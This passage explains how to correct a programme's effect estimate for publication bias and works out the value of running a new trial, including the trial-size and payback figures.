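The corrected effect falls to 0.25 when w is about 2.3, so the programme is a bad investment if non-significant trials were less than about 43% as likely to be published as significant ones (1 ÷ 2.3). In the TESS archive, null results were a third as likely to be published as strong ones. At that rate, w is 3 and the corrected effect is 0.23, so the officials should turn the programme down. The later TESS projects had less bias, so the answer isn't certain, but the officials would know that their decision depends on a publication rate within the range researchers have observed.

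For real studies of different sizes, a selection model with fixed publication rates serves the same purpose. A user can ask an AI agent to run the model at several rates and report which ones would change the decision. A count of registered trials can narrow the range of rates to try. Trim-and-fill is not an adequate substitute for the selection model.

For a national programme or a clinical guideline, officials should commission a full systematic review. Named people should be responsible for it, and its AI tools should be tested as RAISE recommends. If the effect is still close to the threshold for acting after it has been corrected for publication bias, a new trial may be more useful than further analysis of the existing ones.

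Suppose the officials think the true effect is equally likely to be 0.32 (no publication bias) or 0.20. If they fund the programme now, they gain $280 per participant if the effect is 0.32 and lose $200 if it is 0.20, an average gain of $40. If they knew the true effect, they would fund the programme only if it were 0.32, for an average gain of $140. Certainty would be worth the difference, $100 per participant.

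A real trial gives less than certainty. With 1,600 people its standard error is about 0.05, as 100 people gave 0.20 in the original trials. If the officials fund the programme only when the new estimate exceeds 0.25, they will do so 92% of the time if the true effect is 0.32 and 16% of the time if it is 0.20. Their average gain is

0.5 × 0.92 × $280 − 0.5 × 0.16 × $200 = $113,

which is $73 more than without the trial.

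| People in the new trial | Standard error | Value per programme participant |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.10 | $35 |
| 1,600 | 0.05 | $73 |
| 6,400 | 0.025 | $97 |

If the 1,600-person trial costs $1 million, it pays for itself if the programme would reach at least about 14,000 people, ignoring any losses from delaying the programme. A town with 2,000 eligible residents should use the corrected estimate, while a national government should run the trial. The funder will see the result even if no journal publishes it, but should register the analysis plan beforehand so that nobody can search the data for an estimate above 0.25.
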